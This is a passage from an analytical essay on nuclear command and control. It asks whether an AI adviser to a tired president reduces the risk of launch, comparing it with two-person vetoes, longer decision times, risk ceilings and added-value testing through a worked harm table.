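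### The best available alternative

A government can compare the adviser with other ways of dealing with a leader's weaknesses, such as a "two-person rule", under which at least two people must be involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), which met in Chicago in July 2025 to discuss how to prevent nuclear war, called for this rule because people are fallible. According to the University of Chicago, 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts issued the assembly's declaration. They also wanted more human control over nuclear command and more time to check whether information is reliable, because AI is fallible too.

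The laureates treated human weakness as a reason to add a second person, rather than a machine as in the fairness argument. But they did not specify whether that person could refuse. A president already has advisers, so the rule would change little unless he had to consult them or they could stop him.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2020) proposes that two officials confirm the president's order before the Pentagon sends it to the launch crews. They would answer yes or no, without debate, and either could veto an order that was illegal or unwise, or that came from a president mentally unfit to give it. The last ground would cover temporary incapacity, since an official could stop an order the president gave while drunk without removing the president from office. The group prefers officials high in the line of succession, because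 the president cannot fire the vice president or the leaders of Congress.

*Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* describes another proposal, in which the defense secretary would certify that a launch order came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The president can fire both of them, and neither would have to judge whether the warning behind the order was true.

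A government could also give the leader more time. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to end launch on warning, the option of firing before incoming warheads land, and to wait to launch until a nuclear explosion is confirmed on its own or an ally's territory. *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* adds that removing the time pressure also removes the reason to leave the decision to one person. A second gathering of laureates, at the Vatican in July 2026, also asked for longer decision times and a move away from launch on warning. Its declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), does not repeat the two-person rule.

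To apply this standard, researchers would have to test the alternatives on the same warnings as the adviser. In the proposed experiment with rested and tired teams, some tired teams could have an officer with a veto, or ten extra minutes, instead of AI advice. Nobody has measured how often a second official would stop a mistaken order. If the veto did better than the adviser, the standard would permit the adviser only in addition to the veto.

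### Speed and deterrence

Brendan Green's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (2017) gives the main objections to requiring a second person's consent to a nuclear order. Anyone who must approve an order must be reachable, so an enemy could block a U.S. order by cutting off one official. If each of three people had a 95 percent chance of being reached during an attack, the chance of reaching all three would be 86 percent. To address this problem, the Union of Concerned Scientists would let the president decide with one official, or alone, if nobody could reach the others after a nuclear attack.

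Green also expects more vetoes to weaken deterrence, because adversaries might take more risks if they concluded that Washington was less willing to use its weapons. He imagines a conflict in which a nuclear strike is the best way to destroy North Korea's weapons before it can launch them, and doubts that there would be time to persuade Congress. He thinks the choice belongs to the president, who alone has a mandate from the whole country.

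War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* points out that a plan to destroy an enemy's forces often needs speed, while retaliation as punishment does not. Deterrence is therefore a weaker objection to a delay than to a veto, since an official with a veto might refuse to retaliate at all.

Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, takes these objections seriously but still favors requiring agreement within the executive branch. He rejects a role for Congress, partly because deadlock or dissent could make American threats less credible. He also notes that China, India, Israel and Pakistan have more collective arrangements than the United States, so shared authority is at least compatible with a nuclear deterrent.

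Many of these reforms would not help with a false alarm. According to Jonas and McWhorter, reformers generally want several people to approve a first strike, but would leave the president in sole charge once the country is under attack. Jonas and McWhorter agree, because there is so little time. But a false alarm looks like an attack, so an exhausted president who believed it was real could still act alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' plan would also require consent for a response to a warning.

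### A ceiling on risk

Regulators require a new airliner to meet a set safety limit, not just to crash less often than an old one. According to Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours or less.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the arithmetic behind such limits. Aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the aim was fewer than one. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could kill people, so each may cause at most a hundredth of that total, or one accident per billion hours. The limit is absolute, but engineers set it by demanding an improvement on the record of earlier aircraft. There is no equivalent record of nuclear wars from which to derive a limit.

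The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants a reactor to add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbor's risk of sudden death from other accidents. If those accidents killed five in 10,000 people a year, the reactor could add five deaths per 10 million people a year. The NRC also wants the risk to society to be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. It calls these "goals" rather than limits, so exceeding them does not automatically rule out a reactor.

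Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, would apply this approach to nuclear command. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million a year, whether a country uses the latest AI or floppy disks. The existing system might be far above that limit. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimate the risk of a launch caused by a false alarm at 0.02 to 7 percent a year, which is 2,000 to 700,000 times the limit. Even at the lowest estimate, an adviser that halved the risk would be a great improvement but would still leave it at 1,000 times the limit.

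A government could not verify such a ceiling by waiting, because it would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95 percent confidence that they happen less than once in 10 million years. Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale. Proving a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, which would take a century for 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

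Engineers therefore calculate the risk from its parts. Saltini and Pan propose doing this with an event tree, a diagram of what could follow an initial failure and how likely each step is. In their example, an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the error, and if they don't, operators may catch it by checking the original data. If both fail, the false threat could lead to a strike recommendation.

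Suppose that the AI reports a nonexistent threat once a year, the other systems miss one such error in 1,000, the operators miss one in 100, and the president acts on one in 100 of those that reach him. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in 10 million a year, which is at the ceiling. But the operators may struggle to catch the same errors that the other systems miss. If they miss half of those, the risk rises 50-fold to one in 200,000 a year. Aviation engineers know this problem, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309 1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on system safety, treats failures with a common cause separately.

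The president's step is even harder to estimate, because the historical record gives no error rate for it. Shanahan doubts that any current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and recommends the precautionary principle. Saltini and Pan admit that governments may find the risk impossible to calculate with confidence, or unacceptable even at its lowest. They think trying to calculate it would still be worthwhile, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

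A government that cannot calculate the risk can still limit the consequences of a failure. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including time for people to review the output, known facts to check it against, a wider system that works without the AI, and a way for someone to prevent the worst consequences of a failure. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out can meet most of these conditions, but advice to launch within eight minutes meets hardly any.

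### Added value

Under the added-value standard, an adviser passes if it lowers the risk of the whole decision process. The test compares the same leader, staff and procedures with and without the adviser, so joint failures and the leader's use of the advice both count. Unlike a risk ceiling, this standard can permit an adviser that leaves the risk high, as long as the risk is lower than it would be without the adviser. It can also rule out an adviser that is more accurate than the leader and all the staff.

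A standard for judging advisers has to weight errors by the harm they do. Suppose that over ten years an adviser would prevent ten unnecessary alerts, each with a harm of 1, but would add a one in 1,000 chance of a war with a harm of 100,000. It would prevent a harm of 10 and add an expected harm of 100. The government would be better off without the adviser, even though the adviser would almost certainly reduce the number of errors in those ten years.

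Testers would have to look for such effects deliberately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI systems with operators who are "tired, distracted, or under pressure", and simulating attacks to see how the system and its operators respond together. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that nuclear states should report regularly on their AI tools and accept independent audits. These measures would help show whether an adviser that did well in tests also did well in use, although governments would probably keep the most useful results secret.

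The adviser's job matters as much as its quality. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an AI system that would argue that an alarm is false, much as Petrov did. It could not persuade a calm president to strike, which would be its worst failure, but it could persuade him not to respond to a real attack. Sankaran would train it on the few past false alarms, and it would have no real attacks to learn from. Its arguments would be useful only if they were noticeably weaker when the attack was real, which testers would have to check.

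### Three in the morning

In a hypothetical crisis, a president has been awake for 21 hours on the sixth night. At 3 a.m., satellite data indicate two missiles rising from the ocean. Radar cannot detect them yet, and the president has eight minutes to decide whether to fire before they land. An AI adviser rates an attack as more likely than not. The only official on the line is an aide who has slept for five hours.

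Suppose that on such nights the president, deciding alone, would order a strike after 10 percent of harmless events and respond too late to 10 percent of real attacks. The AI adviser would reduce these to 5.5 and 8 percent. An aide with a veto would stop 80 percent of mistaken orders, but also 20 percent of justified ones. If the aide had already read the AI's assessment, he would defer to it more and stop only 60 percent of mistaken orders and 10 percent of justified ones. Count a late response as a harm of 1 and a mistaken strike as 9, and assume that one warning in 100 is real:

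| Arrangement | Mistaken strikes, as a share of harmless events | Late responses, as a share of real attacks | Harm per 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 10 percent | 10 percent | 892 |
| President and AI adviser | 5.5 percent | 8 percent | 491 |
| President and aide with a veto | 2 percent | 28 percent | 181 |
| All three, and the aide sees the AI's assessment | 2.2 percent | 17.2 percent | 198 |
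| All three, and the aide does not see it | 1.1 percent | 26.4 percent | 101 |
| No launch on warning | 0 percent | 100 percent | 10 |

The AI adviser cuts the harm almost in half compared with the impaired president alone. The aide's veto cuts it by four-fifths, so a government that could have only one of them should choose the aide. The best alternative is a policy of not launching on warning.

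Under the added-value standard, an AI adviser with the same accuracy can pass or fail depending on which checks the government already has, who reads the adviser's output, and when. The adviser passes if the president would otherwise decide alone. It fails if an aide has a veto and reads the AI's assessment before deciding, because it weakens the aide's veto, which is a better check. If the aide decides before seeing the assessment, the adviser passes.

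No arrangement that allows launch on warning meets the ceiling, with or without AI. Even the best one leads to a mistaken strike after 1.1 percent of harmless events, so it would meet a limit of one in 10 million a year only if such events occurred less than once in 110,000 years. Ending launch on warning would meet the ceiling, at least for wars that begin with this kind of mistaken strike.

Using the adviser in place of the aide fails all three standards and would raise the harm from 181 to 491. This is a realistic danger because a president can consult a machine at 3 a.m. without waking anyone.

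The strong result for waiting depends on the assumption that few warnings are real. If more than about 12 percent were, the best combination of president, aide and adviser would do less harm than waiting. The table also counts only the harm of responding late, not the harm of the attack itself. If Green is right that hesitation invites attacks, ending launch on warning could do far more harm than the table shows. And a president who waits for an explosion must still decide how to respond, when he will be even more tired. An AI adviser might be more useful in those hours than in the first eight minutes, because the president's staff would have time to check its advice.

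### If the reforms never come

A defender of AI advisers can reply that these alternatives remain mostly proposals. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against requiring congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. A similar bill in 2017 had 81 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to Singh, far short of a majority in either. The Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear strategy still gave the president sole authority, according to Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*. During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) were still urging others to check the president, in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*. The defender can argue that if a tired president will be deciding alone anyway, it would be perverse to deny him good advice because a better system is imaginable.

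This is a good reply to someone who would reject the adviser until Congress passes an ideal law, because a reform that nobody will adopt can't prevent a war. But the practical baseline is still not an impaired leader acting alone, because the president usually has staff even without reform. The staff may have no legal veto, but an aide can still change the president's mind by pointing out that a real first strike would probably involve more than two missiles.

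Some alternatives also need no law. A president could order his staff to keep one rested adviser on duty during a crisis, to wake the vice president for any serious warning, and to give their opinions before they see the AI's. An administration willing to buy, test and install an AI adviser could surely also schedule rest for its human advisers. Presidents may resist rules that imply they are unfit, but an AI that corrects them may meet the same resistance.

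The adviser could also make reform less likely if officials came to think it had solved the problem. Suppose that the aide's veto would otherwise become law in ten years, that warnings come at a steady rate, and that the adviser adds nothing once the veto exists. Using the table's figures, installing the adviser now would reduce total harm unless it delayed the veto by more than about 13 years. The defender's argument therefore holds if reform is hopeless, and probably also if it is merely slow, but not if the adviser itself prevents reform.
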